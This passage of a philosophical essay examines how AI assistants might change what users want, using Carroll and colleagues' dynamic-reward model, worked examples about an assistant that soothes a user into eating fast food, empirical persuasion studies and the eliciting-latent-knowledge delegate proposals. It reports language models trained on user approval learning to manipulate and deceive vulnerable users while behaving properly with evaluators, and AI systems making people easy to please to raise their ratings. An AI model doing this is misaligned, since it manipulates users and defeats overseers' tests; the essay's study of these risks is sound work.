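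She can also ask people changed by other experiences. Soldiers, monks and new parents may each be biased towards the life they ended up with, but the bite hasn't affected any of them. If members of all three groups had lived among vampires for years and agreed that most of the vampires were flourishing, a shared bias would be unlikely to explain their agreement. They couldn't tell her what being a vampire feels like, but they could tell her whether vampires keep their old friends, look after one another and still finish the things they care about. Twenty friends who all accepted the same bite can't provide this independent check, however different they were beforehand.

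## An AI assistant that changes what its user wants

An AI assistant could change its user gradually, while she thinks she is only ordering dinner, whereas the vampire's bite works at once and the woman knows she is choosing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

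In a second version of the story, the assistant helps cause the change. Its developers have trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified. She has presumably eaten fast food before and can imagine the meals well enough, so the difficulty is deciding whether the assistant should serve the values she started with or the ones it gave her.

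### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system acts step by step and a *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The reward function normally stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and they call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
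- Θ is the set of cognitive states Alice can be in. Each one, written θ, includes everything about her that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant, such as suggesting a recipe or ordering a burger.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and Alice moves to θ′ if the assistant does a when they are in s and θ.
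- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that Alice, when in θ, would give to that step. There is one such function for every θ.

T covers both θ and s, so the assistant's actions can change what Alice wants as well as her fridge. Each R_θ can rate any step, so the model can also represent what Alice thinks today about a future in which she wants different things.

The developers still have to choose an objective, U(ξ), which scores a whole sequence of events, ξ. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected score. If one policy is best by every reward function Alice could come to have, the choice of objective is easy. Otherwise, the situation is what Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*, and the developers must decide whose evaluations count.

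Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as part of the state, with a single reward function that takes it as an input, does not avoid that decision, because somebody still has to specify which θ to use when evaluating each step. Using the one Alice has at the time is only one of the possible objectives, and it can go badly wrong even though it may seem natural.

### Three weeks of dinners

Suppose the assistant plans Alice's dinners for three weeks, treating each week as a step. By her initial values, a week of cooking is worth 6 and a week of fast food is worth 2. After a first week of fast food and reassurance, she values each week of fast food at 9. If she cooks, her values stay the same.

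| Values used to score each week | Cooking | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Those she ends with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| Those she holds that week | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 |

Her initial values favour cooking, while her final values and the values she holds each week favour fast food. Nothing in the example is uncertain, so better predictions would not remove the disagreement.

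The totals, like Pettigrew's aggregate utility, assume that the earlier and later Alice use the same scale. If her later enthusiasm were worth only 7 on the earlier scale, scoring each week by her values that week would give fast food 2 + 7 + 7 = 16, and cooking would win. Fast food would still win by her final values, 21 to 18.

The length of the plan matters too. If each week is judged by the values she holds that week, cooking beats fast food by 12 to 11 over two weeks, because one good week of fast food doesn't make up for the bad first one. Over three weeks or more, fast food scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a predictable, permanent change. If the person's average reward after the change would exceed the best average available without it, an assistant that maximises the rewards she reports at the time will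 change her, provided the plan is long enough.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Alice, assuming she would keep her first values if the assistant left her alone.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | What it favours for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the values held at each step | Fast food |
| Final reward | By the values held at the end | Fast food |
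| Initial reward | By the values held at the start | Cooking |
| Natural shifts | By the values she would have had without the assistant | Cooking |
| Constrained real-time | By the values held at each step, but only for policies that leave the course of her values unchanged | Cooking |
| Myopic | By her present values, for the next step only | Cooking |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick |
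| ParetoUD | By every set of values she could reach, compared with doing nothing | Possibly neither |

A system that maximises real-time reward resembles a recommender system that maximises clicks. In the paper's main example, the system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later theory at 100. Over three steps or more, the system earns the most reward by converting him.

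Final reward gives an AI assistant even more freedom to influence people, because what they thought beforehand doesn't count. Even over a single week, it favours fast food for Alice, by 9 to 6. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the judges or hiding information from them.

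Initial reward protects both Alice and Bob, but it can also block changes they would welcome. If the system learned Bob's values while he was a conspiracy theorist and he later gave up those beliefs, it would try to draw him back in. Initial reward also doesn't reliably prevent the assistant from influencing its user. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

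The natural-shifts objective allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but this can defeat the purpose of asking for help. Suppose Alice would have given up after a week without the assistant and come to value fast food at 9 and cooking at 1. Cooking then scores 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 and fast food scores 20. Under this objective, the assistant should order the burgers because Alice would have given up without it, even though that is what she presumably wanted help to avoid.

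The constrained objective rules out any such influence, including helping Alice to care more about her health than she would have on her own. A myopic system cannot plan to change her, but it may do so by accident. It will show a reader clickbait because the headline appeals to her today, without considering how disillusioned she will be tomorrow. Privileged reward works well if somebody picks the right values, but the dispute is about which values are right.

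### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is clearly desirable. A policy qualifies if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, ParetoUD selects one that no other policy can beat under some of those reward functions without scoring lower under others.

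Suppose that doing nothing, which leaves Alice to feed herself, is worth 4 a week by her first values and 6 by her later ones, and that her later values still rate cooking at 1. Over three weeks, fast food fails because it scores 6 by her first values, while doing nothing scores 12. Cooking fails because it scores 3 by her later values, while doing nothing scores 18. No mixture of the two qualifies either, so the assistant should do nothing. If her later values rated cooking at 7, cooking would qualify, scoring 18 against 12 by her first values and 21 against 18 by her later ones. ParetoUD is therefore useful when a person's possible selves disagree only mildly. The paper that proposes it concedes that doing nothing may often be the only option that passes.

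Unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the person will be better off, either. In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. ParetoUD recommends this because each of the reward functions he could have rates it at least as highly as leaving him alone. Yet Charlie used to rate his days at −1, and he will now rate them at −5 because he is anxious and short of his new target. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. I would call it a mistake, since Charlie ends up less satisfied than before.

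They also doubt that any general formula could work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. After exercising, she is glad of nudges and rates them at 100. Bob's model has the same numbers and structure, so an objective that uses only the numbers must treat exercise and conspiracy theories alike.

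A developer could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and Diana's exercise is good for her. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information would help, but doubt that anyone could collect all of it for a system that influences people in countless ways. Their example shows that the developer needs to know something about how people's preferences changed or what they changed to, not just how much people like the result.

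### Evidence of influence since 2024

Early in 2024, much of this was theoretical. Later that year, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick out and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a developer who tested a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training rewards but not how easily real people are manipulated.

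In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality. On a nine-point scale, the average rating among people the first chatbot pushed towards leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people it pushed towards strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with the second chatbot.

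This is less conclusive than it looks. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed towards the middle. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them again, whatever happens in between. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but an experiment that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they did not notice the persuasion, but people can like someone even when they notice that he is trying to persuade them.

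Other changes fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a non-interactive AI condition. The AI did not name any values or argue for a position. The effect had receded by the next task. A brief shift could still matter to someone who makes a decision during the conversation, but it is much less than Alice's lasting conversion. The two studies' results may differ because the chatbot in the other study argued about particular acts, which its users then rated again, while this one did not try to persuade anyone.

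If a conversation can change what someone asks for next, their requests are weak evidence of what they originally wanted. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about repeated choices on social media and extends it to AI assistants. For example, when a user asks an assistant to order fast food for the tenth time, the request may partly reflect the assistant's replies to the first nine.

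*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also models how people and assistants might change each other over many steps. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of her values. At every step, the estimate moves towards her values and her values move towards the estimate. Suppose Alice's concern for healthy eating has fallen from 9 to 5 while the assistant's estimate is still 9. If her concern moves a quarter of the way towards the estimate, and the estimate moves halfway towards her concern, her concern rises to 6 and the estimate falls to 7. An assistant that influences her strongly but updates its estimate slowly will keep pulling her back towards her old values.

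Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in and find that assistants whose influence adapts over time may reduce it. But their model assumes that at any moment some set of values suits the social environment best, and that people do worse the further their values are from it, so lock-in is harmful almost by definition when the environment changes. Alice might instead describe the same pull as help keeping her resolution.

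### Moral choices that change without persuasion

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person would have changed if the system had done nothing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to persuade them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session so the researchers could see who changed their minds.

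Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave usable answers in at least three of the five sessions, held over up to two weeks. On average, they gave their less common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when the choice was harder.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person weighed the patients' features differently from one session to the next. They classed 147 people as stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 as unstable in both. AI models predicted the unstable group's answers less accurately than the stable group's. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

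Some of that difference is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question both ways in one sitting. The trend over time is better evidence of real change. For the unstable group, predictions got worse as people answered more questions after the training session, and this was clear for three of the four training sessions. Random variation alone should have left the errors about the same, unless people were also becoming more careless.

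Even if a change is real, perhaps an AI system should not follow it. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely more heavily on whichever feature they cared about most. They might have worked out what they really thought, or been tired after 200 questions about kidneys. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by looking at choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons. The study also covered only days, with members of the public and imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about how someone's values might change over years with an assistant.

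### Aligning the assistant with its role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to make any of Alice's preferences the target (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, so preferences are evidence about what matters to someone rather than the foundation of it. A numerical reward can still work for a narrow task like buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality, but it is a poor guide for an assistant that will advise someone for years.

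One repair is to aim for informed preferences, those a person would have if she knew more or had thought harder. This works if she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a case where the user has one true reward function but has not yet learned to act on it. A new cook who keeps burning garlic does not prefer it burnt. But if Alice knows all the facts both before and after she changes, her new preferences may be no better informed than her old ones, or the reverse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change and see no way for extra information to resolve it.

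They propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, much as people expect certain conduct from a doctor whatever a particular patient prefers. A good assistant, in their account, admits that it is uncertain about what its user values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It lets her values develop without manipulating her, and it refuses to harm other people for her. Everyone with a stake should help decide these standards.

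This approach handles the second version of Alice's story well. A good dietitian would not calm a patient's justified fears to make her easier to please, and we can say so without deciding whether 27 is better than 18. The approach is less helpful with the first version, where Alice simply changes her mind. She asked the assistant to refuse her later requests and now wants it to ignore that instruction. A good assistant could remind her of the instruction and ask what has changed, but if she insists, it still has to follow either her earlier request or her current one.

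The proposal also depends on distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing someone's values, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit is hard. This is a serious gap, but it is smaller than the one it replaces, because people who could never agree on how much fast food Alice should eat may still agree that her assistant should not mislead her about her health.

### When the change produces its own endorsement

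Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to judge the change itself. They treat some influence on preferences as unavoidable, and want developers to limit it with explicit constraints. The system pursues its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only by policies that meet those constraints. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, asks what she thinks of the whole course of events at the end:

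D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is her preference state at the final time T, and ε_refl is how much dissatisfaction the developers will tolerate. D_refl is high if, looking back, she would prefer some readily available alternative. The idea is sensible enough for a medical treatment or a language course, which people often resent at first but are later glad they finished.

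The paper leaves open how to measure D_refl, but for Alice it can be the number of points by which the best alternative beats what happened, judged by her final values. After three weeks of fast food, fast food scores 27 by those values and cooking scores 3. She would change nothing, so D_refl is 0. After three weeks of cooking, cooking scores 18 and fast food 6, so D_refl is again 0. Both policies pass, however strict the developers are. Like the vampires' approval, Alice's contentment would result from the change itself, so it cannot show that the change was good for her.

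The constraint can even favour more thorough influence. Suppose the reassurance only half works, and Alice comes to value fast food at 5 but still values cooking at 6. Looking back, she would have preferred cooking, by 18 to 15, so D_refl is 3. If the developers allow a score of at most 2, this policy fails, while the one that removes all her doubts passes.

Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. If developers also asked Alice in the first week, she would object, and the fast-food policy would fail the test. But Diana would also object to her first nudge, and a patient might object to the first weeks of a treatment that later helps him. An early check protects people from unwelcome changes by letting them reject whatever conflicts with their present values, but this also blocks changes that they can appreciate only afterwards.

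Much of the protection has to come from the other constraints. *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system from making a user's factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs shape her preferences. The assistant breaks this rule if it calms Alice by telling her that her blood pressure is fine when it isn't, but it may not break the rule if it says nothing false and just makes fast food convenient, cheap and pleasant.

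*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's different kinds of preference, such as her cravings and her long-term commitments. Kanwal and Tran want assistants to help people live up to their commitments, but their formula measures only how much the preferences conflict. Alice can end the conflict either by eating better or by no longer caring about her health. *Empowerment* requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This would count against a policy that made it hard for Alice to return to cooking, but not against one that kept cooking easy while making it unappealing.

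*Bounded influence* is the most promising safeguard, because it doesn't depend on whether Alice approves. At each step, the developers measure the distance between her expected preferences under the assistant's policy and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap both that distance and its total over time. If the caps are low enough, Alice's conversion exceeds them, even though she is delighted with it.

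However, the caps limit the size of a change, not its direction. Under the cap on the total, a small, lasting shift can use up more of the allowance than a large, brief one. A shift of 2 points that lasts 50 weeks uses up 100 points, while a shift of 10 points that lasts five weeks uses up 50. If the assistant helped Alice to enjoy vegetables for the rest of her life, that benefit would use up much of the allowance. Kanwal and Tran present the cap on each step as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far Alice may ever be from the baseline, however slowly she gets there.

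The baseline raises a further problem, because if Alice would have drifted back to fast food by herself, helping her keep her resolution counts as influence and leaving her alone does not. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. Alice's assistant could be compared with a competent dietitian, though this again raises the question of what a good adviser would do.

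Researchers who look for harmful influence in real conversations face a similar difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, uses criteria to separate distorted values from legitimate development. The signs of distortion include a user later saying that the AI talked her into a moral position, or that the position was never really hers. The study counts a case only if explicit evidence shows that the AI caused the change or the regret. This requirement is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it can't detect a change that leaves the user content, so it would miss Alice's case.

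Alice could have given better evidence before she changed. Carroll and colleagues note that their model lets people rate what happens to them but not, directly, changes in their own values, and they suggest adding a way to do this. When Alice first asked for help, she could have allowed the assistant to teach her recipes, remind her of her doctor's advice and tell her if that advice changed, but told it not to try to make her worry less. She would have judged methods she already understood, using values the assistant had not yet altered. If her doctor later told her that an occasional burger would do no harm, the assistant could order one without breaking her rules.

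## Asking one's future selves to judge

Alice could set rules for her assistant in advance because she already understood recipes, doctors and burgers. Nobody could write such rules for a society two centuries from now, whose members have experiences no one has had yet. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) suggests that a person who can't judge such a future could choose somebody to judge it for her, and the natural choice is herself one day older.

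The suggestion comes in the appendices to a report on a narrower problem, which is how to train an AI system to tell people the information it has. In the report's example, a system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. The system seems to have information about the tampering, because it could hardly predict the footage otherwise.

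Christiano and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but in the appendices they assume a solution, so that an AI system answers plain factual questions honestly, and ask how people could use those answers to guide the system. People couldn't just ask how good a plan's consequences would be, because that isn't a plain factual question. For example, deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might take concepts that humans don't yet have.

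### A chain of delegates

Suppose Ruth has an AI system of this kind. In a simplified world without chance, it would choose its next action as follows:

1. The AI considers many actions and predicts the world that each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain a version of Ruth as she would be tomorrow.
2. Ruth asks factual questions about these people and picks the one she would most like to hand her decisions to. If one of them missed a meal and another ate normally, she will probably prefer the one who ate.
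3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick in turn, after asking questions of her own about the same set of worlds.
4. The AI repeats the third step many times. It then takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Ruth can choose a judge who isn't a version of herself. She might prefer someone else if she were about to die, or if she thought another person would decide more wisely. She could even choose a machine.

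The AI works through the whole chain today, by prediction. The last delegate may be centuries away, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to forecast her opinions in any detail. Whatever she wants, she will be unhappy if she has no power to bring it about. The AI can therefore keep people safe, gather resources and influence for them, and wait for them to work out how to use these. An AI with its own goals would have to plan in much the same way for future copies of itself, so a friendly AI of equal ability should be able to do it for people.

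The proposal depends on four stated assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence.
- People accept a future in which AI systems do the basics, judged by present moral views, and otherwise mostly wait for humans to decide what is good.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
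- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

The second assumption matters most to someone reviewing a plan. Carrying out a plan that would soon give a whole population new experiences and new wants is the opposite of waiting, so the proposal would lead her to postpone it while people learn more. She may not have that choice if a rival is moving faster.

The proposal also leaves out some details. The real world involves chance, so each delegate would have to choose a probability distribution over successors, and somebody would have to decide how to combine those successors' wishes. A delegate might find that the AI has left her without food for the night, and wish it had acted differently the week before. The AI would also have to predict how people would answer questions after actions it never takes. Christiano and colleagues offer the proposal as an illustration, and don't insist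 that it is precise or even desirable as it stands.

### Judging only the next day

Paul would say that Ruth can't assign a subjective value to life in a distant and alien society, because she can't imagine living there. With the chain, she doesn't have to try, because she only compares two versions of tomorrow, both consisting of meals, sleep, work and conversation. Her successor does the same a day later, with one more day's experience. If all goes well, the person who finally judges the strange society has come to understand it by small steps, much as Callard's aspirant comes to understand wine. Ruth can start with even less than the aspirant, because she needs no idea of what will turn out to be valuable, only the ability to recognise someone she trusts to keep looking.

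But some transformations can't be split into daily steps. On the evening before the vampire's bite, one of Ruth's possible selves tomorrow is a vampire, and choosing between that self and a human one raises Paul's problem in full. The same is true of the day before a surgeon removes someone's cataracts or a first child is born. Ruth and each of her successors can refuse to delegate to the vampire, but then a thousand careful human delegates might learn a great deal about vampires without any of them learning what it is like to be one. So the chain solves Paul's problem only where people can approach a new way of life gradually or judge it well enough without having lived it.

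### Small errors in a long chain

Each delegate chooses the next by her own values, and these may differ slightly from the values of the person who chose her. Suppose that at each step there is a 99 percent chance that whatever Ruth cares about passes on intact. If the errors are independent and nobody ever corrects one, the chance that it survives 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With daily steps, that is a little over three months. After a year the chance is below 3 percent. For a 90 percent chance of surviving the year, each step would have to succeed about 99.97 percent of the time.

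Correcting errors makes the chain more likely to stay on course, and helps far more than slightly lowering the error rate. Suppose the chain still has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, but a chain that has gone wrong has a 10 percent chance of being corrected at the next step. After 100 steps, the chance that it is on course is about 91 percent, and it stays there however long the chain gets.

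Whether delegates correct an error depends on the kind of error. If one of them wrongly believes that a new drug is harmless, a later one can discover the mistake and be glad to know. But a delegate whose values have changed may see nothing to correct. Suppose the young Russian nobleman passed his decision to the next day's self, every day for thirty years. Each self would be only slightly more comfortable and less indignant than the one before, and each would fully trust his successor, yet the last would keep the estates. In Parfit's terms, a chain of delegates guarantees continuity because each self is closely connected to the next, but the last may have hardly any direct connection to the first.

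Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could make the process go badly wrong. They call this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people in ordinary life depend on "exactly the same bucket brigade". When people decide how to spend the day, they also slightly change who will be deciding tomorrow, and they hope that this will lead somewhere good. People with AI systems can still change slowly and cautiously. On this view, if their descendants can't work out what is good after generations of growth, with every tool they have been able to build, there was never much hope of an answer.

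Dai is less willing to leave the matter to later generations. He thinks the problem needs some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. The breakthrough would have to show the right way to reflect on values, convincingly enough that everyone agrees. People have improved some of their moral views without meeting that very high standard. But without some account of good reflection, Ruth can't say which changes along the chain are errors.

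The comparison with ordinary life helps explain why the steps are small. In her notes on changing values, Brewer writes that she might not wave a wand to immediately become the person she will be after her values change, even though she thinks the change will in some sense be good. One reason she gives is that slow change is generally better. Slow change also leaves time to stop, as it did for the wine student.

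The comparison leaves out the AI, though. In ordinary life, nobody searches thousands of possible tomorrows for the one a person will like best. When an AI does, even a rare flaw in the person's judgement matters, because the search may find a tomorrow she likes only because of that flaw.

### Ten seconds of advertising

Christiano and colleagues give an example of such a flaw. A person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, after much thought, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them.

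If Ruth is that person, she has more than 1,800 daily delegates between the advertisement and her conclusion, and none of them sees anything wrong. On the first day she ate, slept and watched a dull commercial. Her later delegates approve of paperclips, but their approval can't show that she reasoned well, for the same reason that the vampires' praise was uninformative.

Honest answers to factual questions don't expose the trick either. They would reveal that the people smiling on camera are really dead, but not that a safe and well-fed woman has been manipulated, if she has no concepts for how it was done. To her, a clever plan she can't understand looks the same as random noise. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they study could ever yield an AI that reports such influence, so they look for a protection that doesn't require anyone to recognise it.

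### Averaging over the people one might have become

Their idea starts from the fact that successful manipulation is rare unless somebody has selected for it. Ruth could have watched many other commercials. Because she doesn't know how any of them would affect her values, she is indifferent in advance between the future selves she would become after watching them. Nearly all of those selves would think a world full of paperclips is rather bad. So the AI should follow the average verdict of the selves who looked equally good to her beforehand.

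Say there were 1,000 possible advertisements. The one that the marketer chose would lead Ruth to value the paperclip world at 100, and after any of the others she would value it at −10. The average is

(1 × 100 + 999 × (−10)) ÷ 1,000 = −9.89

The AI should therefore not help to bring that world about, and it can reach this result without knowing how the advertisement works.

The result depends on how strongly the converted Ruth feels. If she valued paperclips at a million, the average would be about 990 and she would get her factories. Pettigrew's weighted average had the same weakness when the older nobleman grew greedier. Limiting the scores, or giving each possible self one vote, would remove this weakness. But a vote would ignore how much each self stood to lose.

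A second marketer causes another difficulty. Christiano, discussing the idea with a reader, pointed out that if two AI systems are both trying to manipulate someone, one may succeed whenever the other fails. Varying only the first system's choice would then make no difference, and all of Ruth's possible selves would love paperclips. He hopes to vary all such choices together. If each marketer has 1,000 advertisements, of which one works, only 1,999 of the million combinations (about 0.2 percent) contain a working advertisement. But Ruth's AI would have to predict what would have happened if several other agents had acted differently, and Christiano did not know whether that was realistic. An AI much less capable than the marketer might not know which advertisements the marketer had considered.

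The most troubling problem is that averaging over possible selves discounts good influences too. Imagine a merchant in 1780 who could have picked up any of 1,000 pamphlets, only one of which would have convinced him that the slave trade was wrong. If we average the judgments of all the men he might have become, he should carry on trading. The calculation gives this pamphlet the same weight as the paperclip advertisement, because each changed one self in a thousand. It also discounts a parent's love for her own child. If she had conceived a month later, she would have loved a different child, so almost none of her possible selves love this one.

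The rule can be partly defended, because people can usually find a good argument by more than one route. Given enough time, many of the merchant's possible selves might come across the case against slavery and accept it, while a trick that depends on ten particular seconds of film would still work on very few. The average should therefore be more reliable when the possible selves have had longer to think, and least reliable about insights that depend on an unusual life.

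The reader asked Christiano why the rule wouldn't filter out a friend's good arguments along with the bad ones. Christiano answered that, if it worked, it would filter out anything that significantly changed a person's values unless she had specifically wanted it. She can avoid this by having preferences about what influences her. If Ruth wants to hear her friends' arguments, the selves who never heard them look worse to her than those who did, and so drop out of the average. But if she can't tell whether a particular friend is helping or manipulating her, the rule won't help her find out. In that case, Christiano suggested, people might reflect separately until they are wise enough to decide whom it is safe to talk to, talk only to those they already trust, or commit early to doing without powerful AI advisers.

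Choosing one's influences beforehand offers some protection, but the merchant would have had to choose abolitionist pamphlets before he saw any point in reading them. Influences are also hard to sort in advance. Dai argues that morality is in large part a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it lowers their own status. If he is right, even a conversation with trusted friends mixes reasons with pressure to impress them, and Ruth can't approve the reasons while excluding the pressure.

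### Unusual air

Christiano and colleagues themselves describe a related failure. Suppose people can think properly only in air of a certain composition and pressure. In slightly different air they feel fine at first but eventually go mad, so gradually that an observer can't tell anything is wrong.

Suppose the AI imagines Ruth in a hundred kinds of air, only three of which keep her sane. All hundred versions of her look equally healthy tomorrow. The average verdict comes almost entirely from the 97 who will lose their minds, and the AI would treat their conclusions as the proper result of her reflection. Unlike in the advertisement example, where the unusual self had gone wrong, the unusual selves here are the only ones still thinking clearly, and the other verdicts would outweigh theirs.

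The problem can be fixed by treating the average as a presumption that other arguments can defeat. One such argument is that people are most likely to reason well in a situation that closely resembles the conditions in which humans have always lived. Christiano and colleagues do not favour whatever would happen by default, since a hostile AI may already have shaped it. They would have the AI watch for changes that might disrupt people's thinking, shield people from some of them, and perhaps agree with other AI systems to change things slowly.

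This works well for the air, because nobody's ideals depend on having more argon. It is less useful for judging new ways of life. A society whose members have a new sense, or feel emotions nobody has felt before, is unlike any in human history. If resemblance to the past decides whose judgement counts, the judgement of the delegates who know such a society best will count least. An AI could keep food, sleep and air familiar while letting people's work and friendships change, but it would need some idea of which conditions good reasoning depends on.

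### A judge from outside the world judged

Ruth's own AI might also manipulate people, as Alice's assistant did when its developers trained it to maximise her satisfaction. Gathering resources for people in a competitive economy is hard, and changing them so that they are delighted with whatever they get might be much easier.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want someone from outside a world to evaluate it. Suppose the AI can either work hard, creating a future its inhabitants rate 7, or make people easy to please, creating one its inhabitants rate 10. If the inhabitants' ratings decide, the AI should make people easy to please. A delegate from a third future could instead ask the AI what happens in each, and might rate the first 6 and the second 2. She can consider the inhabitants' delight and ask what caused it.

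The same judge has to rate both futures. If the people in each future rated only the other, the manipulated people might despise the harder-working world and rate it 1, while its inhabitants rated the manipulated world 3. The manipulated world would again get the higher score.

The outside judge must also have escaped the manipulation. If everyone saw the paperclip advertisement before the futures diverged, a judge from any of them will love paperclips, so she still needs the protection of averaging. An outsider may also be wrong without being manipulated. Christiano and colleagues consider it a serious complication that her preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she is judging. For example, a hearing judge who reads an accurate description of a signing community may rate it lower because it lacks music. Keeping the judge outside stops the AI from using the future she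 judges to win her approval, but it also means she has not lived the life in question, which is the problem Paul's argument starts from.

### When reviewers fall back on the inhabitants

In the forum post *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Uesato argues that the proposal protects against manipulation by having people judge outcomes in foresight. The AI may learn what its actions lead to by trying them and watching, but people should decide which predicted outcome is better before it happens, while it can't yet have affected them. This argument counts against asking one's future selves to judge a future that seems bewildering from outside, tempting as that is, because that future would already have affected them.

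Uesato thinks that this protection can be lost even when the procedure seems unchanged. Even someone who has never heard of manipulation can see that a society obsessed with paperclips has gone wrong. But realistic futures may contain new technologies, ideologies and social norms, and people whose preferences today's reviewers find very strange. A reviewer who can't make sense of these futures may rank them by how happy their inhabitants seem. She is then judging in advance but relying on the inhabitants' judgment in hindsight, so the AI can again do well by making people easy to please.

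The evidence she receives can also shift the judging to the future's inhabitants. Camera footage lets her form her own opinion. If the AI shows her reports that the inhabitants would write about their lives, they do more of the judging. In the extreme case, she sees only the score they would give their future and makes no judgment of her own.

To prevent this, Uesato wants to help reviewers understand more beforehand. AI systems could break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can handle, or argue opposite sides in front of her. He does not expect such help to keep up with AI indefinitely, but thinks there is a good chance it will for a long time. He thinks judges from other possible futures would still need this help, since they may find the world they are judging just as strange.

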